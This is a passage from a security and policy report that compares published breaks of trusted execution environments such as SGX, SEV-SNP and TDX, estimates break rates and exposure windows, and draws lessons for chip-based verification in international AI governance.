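Comparisons between manufacturers are affected by what people decide to report to the CVE register of vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006), an early analysis of the register, calls its source an "uncontrolled population" of researchers and companies with different goals. Intel claims that AMD reported 77 per cent more flaws in confidential-computing firmware from 2023 to 2025, but the difference could reflect worse firmware, fuller reporting or more searching. The break count for those years, two for AMD and one for Intel, is far too small to show which.

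### The delay before the first break

The next table shows the delay under the strict rule and under a looser one that also includes borderline attacks and those that depend on the protected program. The last column counts strict breaks in each product's first 34 months, which is TDX's current age.

| Product | On sale | First software break | Delay, strict rule | Delay, loose rule | Breaks in first 34 months |
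|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | 2015 | Foreshadow, August 2018 | About 36 months | About 18 months (cache attacks, February 2017) | 0 |
| SEV | June 2017 | SEVered, May 2018 | 11 months | 11 months | 2 |
| SEV-ES | 2017 to 2019 | Remapping, known since May 2018 | 0 to 11 months | 0 to 11 months | Same two flaws |
| SEV-SNP | March 2021 | CacheWarp, November 2023 | 32 months | 5 months (CipherLeaks) | 1 |
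| TDX | December 2023 | Debug mode, February 2026 | 26 months | 4 months (Heckler) | 1 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2023 | None listed | About 3 years so far | About 3 years so far | 0 |

Under the loose rule, the delay fell with each new design, from about 18 months for SGX to four for TDX. Under the strict rule, the delay shows no trend, and SEV-SNP and TDX look far better than the original SEV. Researchers found small leaks sooner in the newer products, but took two years or more to find a flaw that exposed everything. A buyer whose software resists side channels can reasonably prefer the strict figures, but few buyers have such software.

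Counting physical attacks would change the strict column too. A voltage attack reached Milan's attestation keys five months after Milan's release, and TEE.fail reached TDX 22 months after release. Game consoles, whose makers do defend against the consoles' owners, lasted 13 to 148 months.

New software often goes longer before its first exploitable flaw is found than between the first and the second. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and server software, and found this pattern in 431 releases (62 per cent). The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, about one and a half times the next interval. If the easiest flaws surfaced first, discoveries would be fastest just after release and then slow down. The researchers call the long first wait the honeymoon effect and suggest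 that attackers need time to learn a new system before they can find its flaws.

The pattern seems to hold for SEV-SNP. CacheWarp came after 32 months and RMPocalypse 23 months later, so the first interval was 1.4 times as long as the second. The next three breaks, StackWarp, Fabricked and BreakFAST, followed at intervals of three months or less. SGX had three quiet years and then seven breaks in three years. The original SEV fits less well, because its first break came within a year and the next not until 2019.

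Clark and colleagues also found that 77 per cent of first flaws already existed in an earlier release. When the first flaw was new to the release, the honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high, which supports their explanation. For SGX, the first break was an inherited flaw in all seven processor generations after Skylake. In the software study, about a fifth of first flaws were already public on release day, as Plundervolt was when Comet Lake went on sale.

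Their numbers do not apply directly to trusted execution hardware. A new program release arrives every few months and costs an attacker little to obtain, whereas a new server design takes years and the machines are expensive. The familiarity mechanism should still apply, which matters to buyers because a new TEE with no published breaks may be one that few people have yet learned to attack. In *Blood in the Water* (2010), Clark, Blaze and Smith suggest that security protocols, hash functions and virtual machines also have quiet periods, but they call their analysis "cursory".

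### Classes of flaw from one version to the next

The third comparison lists the kinds of weakness by version. "New" means that the kind first appeared in that manufacturer's products with that version, "inherited" means that it came from an earlier version, and "closed" means that the redesign removed it. A dash means that the yearly list and the earlier sections give no example.

| Class of flaw | SGX on client chips | SGX on servers | SEV | SEV-ES | SEV-SNP | TDX |
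|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover data in shared parts of the processor | New | Inherited | – | – | New (Skyfall) | Known leaks closed, new ones in the TDX module |
| Registers saved without encryption | – | – | New | Closed | Closed | – |
| Host can rearrange encrypted memory | – | – | New | Inherited | Closed | – |
| Host disturbs a running program through processor controls | New, then closed | – | – | Disputed by AMD | Present (CacheWarp, StackWarp) | Closed before release |
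| Errors in set-up or management code | – | – | New | Inherited | Old ones closed, new ones found | New |
| Encrypted memory without freshness | Absent | New | New | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited |
| Leaks that depend on the program | New | Inherited | New | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited |

AMD's two redesigns each closed the class of flaw they targeted. SEV-SNP still has five open classes, as many as the original SEV, because two others opened, leftover data in the processor and host interference through processor controls. Rearranged memory is listed as closed, but it stays closed only while the reverse map table works, and RMPocalypse and Fabricked defeat that table.

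Freshness is the one protection that a product lost by design, when SGX moved from client chips to servers.

Li and colleagues offer a reason why one class of flaw replaces another. They find that attacks on design flaws often succeed because the untrusted host still manages some resource in a corner case that the designers did not adequately protect. A server TEE cannot remove the host entirely, because the cloud company has to schedule machines and allocate memory. Each version can only change what the host controls, and new flaws appear at the new boundary.

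### Research attention

The number of published breaks depends partly on how many researchers are looking for them. Ozment and Schechter point out that a discovery rate measures difficulty only when divided by the effort and skill of the people searching, and that vulnerability reports record neither. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and 21 for the Tomcat web server. In both projects, the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

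The TEE field is so small that one group's work can change a total. One team at ETH Zurich produced three of the eight SEV-SNP breaks, and two teams produced all five memory attacks since 2024. SGX's columns are empty after 2023, probably in part because researchers moved on after Intel removed SGX from new consumer chips.

A low count may also leave out a lot of research. In 2021, when we counted no software breaks for SGX, researchers published a way to track an enclave's path through its code by observing how the processor fetches instructions. *AEX-NStep* cites this attack along with many similar ones. We count none of them because the leak depends on the program.

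*Risk Analysis of Intel SGX and Other TEEs* treats the variety of attacks, and the frequency with which new Intel flaws appear, as grounds to doubt that SGX can be secure at all. By contrast, Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, argued that a long history of bugs is a poor guide to how secure a product is now compared with others. Christey, who worked on vulnerability data at the research organisation MITRE, suggested asking who has audited the product, how thoroughly, and how complex its latest flaws are. By then, an attacker had to invent a new technique to attack Sendmail, a mail program notorious for its bugs.

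On Christey's last question, the newer TEEs do not yet look like Sendmail. If only difficult flaws remained, recent attacks should be more delicate, but RMPocalypse needs one 8-byte overwrite and worked every time, and the TDX debug flaw was a logical error. TDX has the better claim to having been audited, since outside companies had access to its source code in three reviews.

### One technique, many breaks

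Statistical tests usually assume that events are independent, but breaks are not, as the run of SGX attacks after Spectre and Meltdown showed. Grouped by cause instead of by fix, SGX's ten breaks fall to about five: data left over from discarded instructions, access by the graphics unit, voltage control, the power meter and ÆPIC Leak. SEV-SNP's eight breaks become six if Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior count as a single weakness in how the on-chip network routes requests.

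Grouping the flaws by cause gives SGX about five causes in 11 years and SEV-SNP six in less than six years, so SEV-SNP looks worse than in the ungrouped list. The seven physical attacks have two causes, voltage tampering and missing freshness, or three if AMD's lack of a start-up check before BadRAM counts separately. Both groupings are valid, since counting by fix measures the work of customers who must install updates and counting by cause is more informative about the design.

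### Newer products have had less time

Dividing breaks by years on sale is the obvious correction for age. It gives SGX 0.9 software breaks a year, SEV and SEV-ES 0.3, SEV-SNP 1.4 and TDX 0.4. These figures look very different, but small counts vary a great deal by chance. If breaks arrived at random at a constant rate, these are the rates that would be statistically compatible with each count at the 95 per cent level:

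| Product | Breaks | Years on sale | Breaks a year | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | 10 | 11.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| SEV and SEV-ES | 3 | 9.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| SEV-SNP | 8 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| TDX | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.01 to 2.0 |

A single rate of 0.8 breaks a year lies within all four ranges, so the counts alone are not enough to conclude that any family is better than another. The ranges understate the uncertainty, because breaks arrive in clusters. The figures for the first 34 months, from none for SGX to two for SEV, are no more conclusive.

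### Definitions that move, and flaws nobody has published

Manufacturers change what counts as a flaw when they change the threat model. Memory remapping was a known limit of SEV-ES but would be a vulnerability in SEV-SNP. Promising protection against physical attackers would be a larger change, since every interposer attack would become a defect that the manufacturer had to repair. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) considers this unlikely because it would require new TEE designs, and mentions that an independent party could instead certify where the hardware is.

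Publication also lags behind discovery. AMD knew about RMPocalypse, StackWarp, Fabricked and BreakFAST for between 228 and 297 days before they were made public. If those gaps are typical, the list for October 2026 contains few flaws that researchers reported after February, and manufacturers may already know about the next several to be published.

Some flaws never enter the record. OpenBSD's developers fixed many vulnerabilities in an early audit without reporting them, so Ozment and Schechter began their count after that audit. Google's review of TDX before release had the same effect, and TDX's published count is lower because flaws were fixed early. Intelligence agencies and criminals may also know of unpublished flaws, which no count can include.

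### Do discoveries slow down with age?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that researchers find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods, even as known flaws are repaired. Ozment and Schechter report that he found no convincing decline in this rate for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0, and that he did find one for Red Hat Linux 6.2, but with confounding factors.

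"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, whose developers had long put security first, to the version that introduced each one. Of these, 87 (62 per cent) were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop, and a fitted model suggested that researchers had found about two thirds of them. Finding half of them took at least 2.6 years.

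Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added 1,630 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure with age, but recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones.

The same test applies to Skylake, the SGX design that researchers have known longest. Of its nine breaks, seven became public from 2018 to 2020 and two from 2021 to 2023. With so few events, a constant rate would produce a split at least this uneven about 18 per cent of the time, so the resemblance to OpenBSD's decline may be chance. The median Skylake flaw, CacheOut, became public about four and a half years after the chip went on sale, so flaws in chips seem to take longer to become public than those in OpenBSD did.

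Whether the OpenBSD result applies to processors depends on how much of a design is kept from one product to the next. At least 61 per cent of the code in the last OpenBSD version studied had not changed since the study began, so old repairs continued to protect new versions. Processor makers reuse designs too. *RemembERR*, a database of errata (design bugs that manufacturers publish after a chip has shipped), contains 2,563 entries for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022, covering 1,128 distinct bugs. Intel's 2,057 entries cover 743 bugs, an average of 2.8 entries per bug, while AMD's 506 cover 385, an average of 1.3.

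Some of those repetitions are bugs listed in the documents for several processor generations, just as Downfall affected every SGX generation in the survey by van Schaik and colleagues. The figures are more relevant than any software study because they concern hardware directly, but most errata have nothing to do with security. Intel's higher ratio may also reflect how the company organises its documents.

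*ISAAC* (2025), a proposal for faster processor testing, adds that errata often involve sequences of events that engineers did not test thoroughly before manufacture. Its example is a twelfth-generation Intel Core processor that can save a floating-point data pointer incorrectly under rare conditions. Even tests that cover nearly all of a design do not guarantee that it works correctly. So there is little reason to expect a redesigned part to be free of flaws at release, and the software studies suggest that it gets safer only as people find and fix them.

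### Are flaws running out, or only moving?

The optimistic reading is that manufacturers are closing design flaws and attackers have to resort to physical access. Intel's record is the best evidence for this reading. SGX has had no software break on the list since Downfall in 2023. TDX has had one, which a cloud company found with access to the source code and Intel fixed before it became public. Meanwhile, four of the five memory attacks since late 2024 worked on Intel servers. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) cites SEV-SNP as a redesign made specifically to close the memory-integrity gaps in earlier SEV. It argues that known vulnerabilities should not stop researchers from using TEEs to prove that they ran their experiments honestly.

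AMD's record contradicts the claim that closed flaws drove researchers towards hardware. If they had, software breaks should have become rarer as physical ones multiplied, but seven of SEV-SNP's eight software breaks came in 2025 and 2026. Shen and Qin used software alone to obtain the root of Milan's attestation keys, which a voltage attack had already obtained in 2021. Physical attacks may also have increased simply because the equipment turned out to be cheap.

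The pessimistic view is that every redesign adds complexity, which introduces new flaws at a steady rate. The strongest evidence for this is in the table of flaw classes, where new errors in set-up and management code appeared in both SEV-SNP and TDX just as older classes disappeared. The clearest example is live migration, introduced in TDX 1.5, which contained most of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's review and the debug flaw that Google found later. Ice Lake's new core likewise introduced ÆPIC Leak.

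This argument's weak point is its assumption of a steady rate. A constant rate fits the yearly counts only because they are too small to rule out much, and they range from none in 2024 to seven in 2026. Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant link between the amount of new code in an OpenBSD version and the number of flaws it introduced, though they had few versions to compare. Some new breaks also come from old parts. StackWarp had been in AMD's cores since 2017 and Downfall in Intel's since 2015, and simpler successors that reused those cores would have had the same flaws.

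The yearly counts thus support the optimists for Intel and the pessimists for AMD, while the delays support either side depending on the counting rule. The table of classes fits a narrower claim better than either view, namely that redesigns reliably remove the weaknesses researchers have already published, but there is no sign yet that they reduce the number of new ones.

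## What the record predicts for hardware-based AI governance

Some proposals for governing AI would use trusted hardware to check on the owners of AI chips. The chips would report their location or the work they have done to a regulator or treaty body, or would refuse to run without permission. Like TEEs, these mechanisms depend on secret keys inside the chip, signed statements, and firmware that the owner cannot alter. Redesigns of TEEs have removed known weaknesses without reducing the number of new ones, so a regime built on such chips would probably suffer breaks during its lifetime. The published record allows a rough estimate of how many there would be and how long each would matter.

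### Training records, location checks and usage limits

Regulators often identify powerful AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, no government has an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report.

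An attested training record could show that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or its data. The training program would run inside a TEE, which would sign the record. Ordinary attestation is not enough, because it identifies only what the TEE loaded at the start, and bugs in machine-learning software can let an attacker change the program's behaviour later. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* describes a monitor inside a TDX virtual machine that checks the program's memory writes and signs a report on whether the requested model alone produced an output. In tests on small models, requests took 1.07 to 2.13 times as long. The system covers the outputs of a finished model, and recording a training run across many GPUs would be much harder. It also assumes that TDX itself is sound and excludes physical attacks, so TEE.fail would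 undermine its reports.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to sign and return a message from a server at a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that a software-only version is feasible and relatively cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of several dozen servers and less than $1 million over several years.

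With usage limits, the chip itself enforces the rule. In a scheme that Ansari attributes to RAND, an American research organisation, a GPU whose licence has expired runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, FlexHEG. A second chip, the guarantee processor, sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and inspects everything that passes in or out. It could sign training records, check location and enforce limits. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its signing key and can also disable the AI chip permanently.

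### How the proposals account for earlier breaks

Ansari calls SGX's history "cautionary" and cites Foreshadow and Plundervolt as evidence that secure enclaves are hard to build. Ansari still considers TDX more relevant to governance than SGX, because TDX can protect a whole training environment, and Nvidia's H100 the most relevant, because its TEE is on the AI chip itself. This ranking reflects what each product protects more than its security record. The H100 depends on a CPU's attestation, which the TEE.fail attack forged.

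Given this record, Ansari argues that governance hardware need only be tamper-evident, not tamper-proof, so that inspectors can tell afterwards if someone has interfered with it. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines accounts of nuclear material with inspections and surveillance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that tamper-evident chips, with seals and video surveillance as part of the method, are one to five years away. It says that it is unclear how well existing on-chip cryptography resists attack and that new chips could be necessary.

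Tamper evidence suits physical attacks, since an inspector can find a device such as an interposer. But a regime that relied on seals would have missed 22 of the 29 breaks in the yearly count above, because those attacks needed only software and would have left the seals intact. StackWarp, for example, is an attack that the host runs entirely in software.

Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that could resist even a state, but accept that early versions may fall short. They expect some flaws to be found and would rely on inspections, espionage and rewards for whistleblowers to make exploiting them risky, while engineers corrected each flaw in the next generation. The record supports part of this plan, because manufacturers have usually removed known flaws from later designs, but it gives no reason to expect the next generation to be free of new ones.

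### A bill in Congress and a location check in use

US policy has so far focused on where chips are located. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). In early December congressional leaders cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

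The act asks for much less than the proposals above. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts periodic on-site audits instead of software or hardware mechanisms. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law is enacted. Any technical check would therefore probably use existing chip features and have their weaknesses. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version did not require location tracking or remote shutdown. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online.

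The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

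On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool if they are outside the United States (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool collects operating data and network delays from each server, and the GPU signs the data with a certificate built in at manufacture (CafeF, *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, 2026). It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), but Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or precisely how audits will verify location.

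This check works only while each GPU's secret key stays inside that GPU. A short network delay proves only that something holding the key is near the measuring server, so someone who had extracted the key could answer from an approved data centre while the chip worked elsewhere. No break in the yearly list extracted such a key from an Nvidia GPU, although few outsiders have been able to study the design. Smugglers may not need a key, because they can avoid enrolling the chip. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the number that Fleet Intelligence covers.

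### A forecast from the Skylake record

Three quantities give a first estimate of what a regime should expect. Let r be the number of breaks a year, w the exposure window after each one, and L the chip's service life. With r and L measured in years and w converted to a fraction of a year:

- Expected breaks during the chip's life = r × L
- Share of the time exposed ≈ r × w, as long as this product is below one

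Skylake had nine breaks in about eight years, so r is 1.125 breaks per year. If each repair takes 52 days, the median wait for a BIOS update, the chip is exposed for 1.125 × 52/365, or about 16 per cent of the time. The share rises to about 35 per cent if each repair takes the 112 days Intel needed to complete its first TCB recovery for ÆPIC Leak, and to about 65 per cent if each takes the 210 days Intel originally planned.

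The next table applies the formula to other rates from the record, assuming a five-year service life. The 365-day column matches Intel's current default, under which clients receive new reference data a year after disclosure.

| Source of the rate | Breaks a year | Expected breaks in five years | 52 days | 112 days | 210 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDX, software breaks only | 0.4 | 2 | 6% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
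| Single rate compatible with all four families | 0.8 | 4 | 11% | 25% | 46% | 80% |
| Skylake | 1.1 | 5.6 | 16% | 35% | 65% | Above one |
| SEV-SNP | 1.4 | 7 | 20% | 43% | 81% | Above one |

If breaks arrive at random at 0.4 a year, the lowest rate, the chance of at least one in five years is 86 per cent. At 0.8 a year, it is 98 per cent.

The simple product overstates the exposure when windows overlap, because it counts the overlapping days twice. If breaks arrive at random, the exact exposed share is 1 − e^(−rw), which lowers the 35 per cent to 29 and the 65 per cent to 48. The correction is small for short windows, but the formula still works when the product exceeds one, as it does for Skylake with a 365-day window, where the exposed share is about 68 per cent.

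A verifier can eliminate the formal window by requiring the newest reference data on the day of disclosure, but honest operators who have not yet installed the fix will then fail the check. Secret Network and PowerDVD faced the same choice between admitting vulnerable machines and turning away legitimate users. A governance regime would face that choice for a share of the time roughly equal to r × w.

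### Breaks that no update can repair

The forecast assumes that each window closes, but when a flaw is in the chip's circuits or in a key fixed at manufacture, the window w lasts for the rest of the chip's life. TEE.fail became public 22 months after TDX's general release, so a server bought at release and kept for five years would be exposed to it for 38 of its 60 months. A server of the same design bought after the attack became public would be exposed from its first day.

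Let u be the yearly rate of such unrepairable breaks. If they arrive at random, the average share of its life that a chip spends exposed is

1 − (1 − e^(−uL)) / (uL)

If unrepairable breaks occur once every ten years on average, a chip with a five-year life is exposed for an average of 21 per cent of that life. The chance of such a break during the chip's life is only 39 per cent, but when one occurs it leaves a little over half of that life exposed on average. Ordinary breaks that Intel patches after 112 days expose the chip for about as long if they occur eight times as often, at 0.8 a year.

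The record looks worse than one unrepairable break in ten years. SEV-SNP has had two in 5.6 years, the missing freshness and the extraction of the Milan root key. At that rate, the average chip would be exposed for about half of its life. Two events are far too few to establish a rate, and the root-key extraction affects only one generation, but the two events suggest that unrepairable breaks should concern a regime's designers more than the total number of breaks.

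### Breaks that arrive together

Skylake went three years without a published break, although its average rate predicts three or four in that time. If the rate were constant, the chance of such a gap would be about 3 per cent. From 2018 to 2020 the rate was 2.3 a year. At that rate, the simple formula gives a chip exposed for about 72 per cent of the time with a 112-day window, and more than 100 per cent with a 210-day window.

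Vulnerabilities come in clusters, so a budget for inspections and repairs based only on the quiet years would be far too small. A budget based on the correct average would leave spare capacity for years and then fall short when several repairs were needed at once. Clusters also affect many designs together, so a regime that had spread its chips across the generations from Skylake to Coffee Lake would have gained almost no protection.

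The chips were also vulnerable in years without published flaws, because the flaws were already in the hardware and the formula includes them only from the date of publication.

### Would governance hardware break less often?

A governance mechanism could be much simpler than a TEE. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks, of at most about 40,000 transistors each, control essential parts of the chip. Each block checks a licence and counts down an allowance. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. By comparison, version 1.5 of the TDX module alone added almost 35,000 lines of code. The Xbox One's small boot ROM is an encouraging precedent, though other consoles with small boot ROMs failed early.

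*What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, argues that most TEE vulnerabilities arise because customers share a processor, so a dedicated device avoids the largest class of attack. Putting the governance circuit on separate hardware that runs no customer code would also give attackers fewer ways in.

The more useful designs are much less simple. Petrie and colleagues say FlexHEG's guarantee processor would ideally be general-purpose. Its rules would change through firmware updates, and it would have to combine evidence from many devices and perhaps test a model's abilities during training. This makes it more like the TDX module than a licence counter. A low break rate is plausible for a circuit that only checks licences, but much less plausible for a programmable system that can verify almost any claim about a training run.

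A cheat is also more likely to be discovered when more chips are involved. Ansari notes that training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators. Suppose that tampering with one chip carries a 0.1 per cent risk of discovery. The chance of tampering with 1,000 chips unnoticed is then 0.999^1,000, or 37 per cent, and with 5,000 chips it is below 1 per cent. Random inspections would raise the risk further. If a cheat has altered a tenth of the chips, inspectors who open 30 at random have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip.

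These figures assume that each chip needs separate work and that inspectors recognise tampering. But a software attack can run on every server in a data centre with no extra labour. A stolen attestation key can be worse, because it can sign for many machines that do not exist. A registry of every chip and its key would limit that damage, because the verifier would notice if one chip signed for two places or appeared to do more work than it could. A cheater would then need roughly as many keys as false machines. The protection from having large numbers of chips depends on this kind of accounting, which current attestation services for CPUs do not provide.

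### Owners, states and unpublished flaws

Other differences point to a higher rate of breaks. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but a governance regime cannot, because the party it monitors owns the machines. TDX has had one software break in 2.8 years, or 0.4 a year. Including the physical attacks TEE.fail and DDRop raises the rate to 1.1 a year, about the same as Skylake's, and no update can fix either attack.

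Unlike academic researchers, states can also use legal powers and pay for laboratories that open chips, an attack no TEE design can withstand. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of the processors they ship, and that a government could compel them to hand these over. The post describes this as speculative. It notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand.

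If the argument is right, an agreement that relied on American-designed chips would favour the United States, which could forge records without breaking any hardware. Other governments would know this. Petrie and colleagues respond by proposing an open design, with production supervised to every party's satisfaction. That would prevent such forgery only if no manufacturer or government kept a copy of the keys.

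The formula does not show that unpublished flaws lengthen the window. If a hostile state had found ÆPIC Leak at the same time as the researchers, its window would have been 359 days, from their private report to Intel's first recovery. With that window and Skylake's rate, r × w is about 1.1, so a state that found flaws as early as researchers did could usually have had at least one working attack. Most states would not find every flaw that academics find, but some would also find flaws that academics miss.

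### AI systems that search for flaws

Better AI tools could raise the rate further. Companies already use AI to examine the firmware that protects confidential virtual machines. For example, Google's second review of TDX, published in 2026, used the Gemini language model. It produced fewer confirmed vulnerabilities than the earlier reviews but a larger number of lesser findings, and the reviews differed too much to isolate Gemini's contribution.

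If a chip has a fixed number of flaws, AI that speeds up discovery brings the same breaks forward. If researchers had published Skylake's nine breaks within two years instead of eight, the rate would have been 4.5 a year, and even a 52-day window would have left the chip exposed for about 64 per cent of that period. Later years would have had fewer breaks. But AI does not speed up the manufacture and installation of new chips nearly as much, so flaws in the silicon would be found earlier and stay open for longer.

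Defenders can use the same tools before release. Petrie and colleagues suggest having AI systems write the verification software, and using at least as much computing power to have other AI systems check it. Google's first review of TDX found ten flaws early enough for Intel to correct them all before the production release. Rival states would also insist on an open design before trusting it, and anyone could then search it for flaws, as happened after AMD published part of its firmware. An open design would probably have more published flaws in its first years than a secret one, which is acceptable if most of them are found before the regime depends on the chips.

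### Planning for replacement and revocation

Replacing chips is too slow to be the main response to an unrepairable break. Ansari cites a report for the Center for a New American Security by Aarne and colleagues, which estimates that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. That total of five and a half to eight years is longer than the service life assumed above, though a corrected version of an existing design might arrive sooner. Retiring chips after three years instead of five would lower the exposure from 21 to 14 per cent at one unrepairable break per decade, at considerable cost. Earlier retirement would not help if the new chips had the same flaw, and every generation of server TEE so far has kept deterministic memory encryption.

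A regime therefore needs a fallback for the years between a break and a replacement. It could keep inspectors and metering equipment ready, use chips from manufacturers whose designs have little in common, and rerun parts of a workload elsewhere. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that when several operators run the same work, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, but each additional operator that holds a secret adds another way for it to leak. Rerunning work could help verify claims about what a training run did, but the model itself would have to stay at as few sites as possible.

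Forced updates would shorten the time that chips stay exposed to flaws that firmware can fix. FlexHEG chips could be designed to stop working unless they installed new firmware about every three months. If each fix were ready on the day of disclosure, no working chip would go unrepaired for more than about 90 days. With flaws disclosed at Skylake's rate, chips would then be exposed at most 28 per cent of the time. Forced updates would remove the delays caused by motherboard makers and owners, but would not help with a flaw like Milan's, which let a chip report a firmware version that it did not have.

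Revocation works best when the verifier can reject one chip without rejecting its whole generation. That requires a separate key for each chip, a current list of stolen keys, and software that checks the list. Intel's planned ownership endorsements are one way to recover afterwards. After a factory reset, the server receives a new identity, its old endorsement stops working, and the operator must vouch for it again. If attackers can extract the root keys from every chip of a design, the whole generation has to be revoked.

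It would be safer for revocation to invalidate a chip's attestations than to switch the chip off automatically. The owner would accept inspections until a replacement arrived. If revocation shut chips down, publishing an attack on a popular chip could disable hospitals and businesses along with anyone breaking the rules, and governments would hesitate to revoke anything.

Verifiers should also collect signed records as chips produce them and store copies out of the owner's reach. Someone who extracts a key years later can sign a false record with an old date, and a verifier cannot tell from the signature alone when it was made. A copy that the verifier received before the key was extracted is much harder to dispute.

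### What a verifier should conclude when a break is announced

A new break is evidence about the hardware, but it is not by itself evidence that anyone has cheated. Suppose a verifier initially sees a 10 per cent chance that a developer has trained a forbidden model. If a cheat could produce clean records only one time in 100, seeing clean records lowers that chance to about 0.1 per cent. If a published break then implies that a cheat could have produced them half the time, the chance rises to about 5 per cent. If a cheat could always have produced them, the chance returns to the original 10 per cent and goes no higher, because the records no longer provide evidence either way.

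When an attack is published, how much more suspicious a verifier should become depends on what the attack requires. If inspectors have had access to the site, an attack that needs an interposer in every server matters less for a run on 5,000 chips than one that works through software. The verifier should also reconsider records from before the publication date. The flaw behind Downfall was in Intel's chips for eight years before it became public, and a similar flaw in governance hardware could cast doubt on every record since the chips went into service.

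AMD's severity scores, which rate StackWarp low and leave out TEE.fail, are a poor guide to these questions. A regime would need its own engineers to test each attack on the chips it relies on and decide whether the attack would let an owner falsify a record.

The parties should agree on their response before the first break. An agreement could specify how soon owners must install a fix, which records the verifier will re-examine, and how many extra inspections each class of break permits. Without such terms, each newly announced break would set off a negotiation when trust was lowest, and a party that wanted to leave the agreement could use an ordinary hardware flaw as its excuse. At the rates in the record, such negotiations would occur about every one to three years for each product family.
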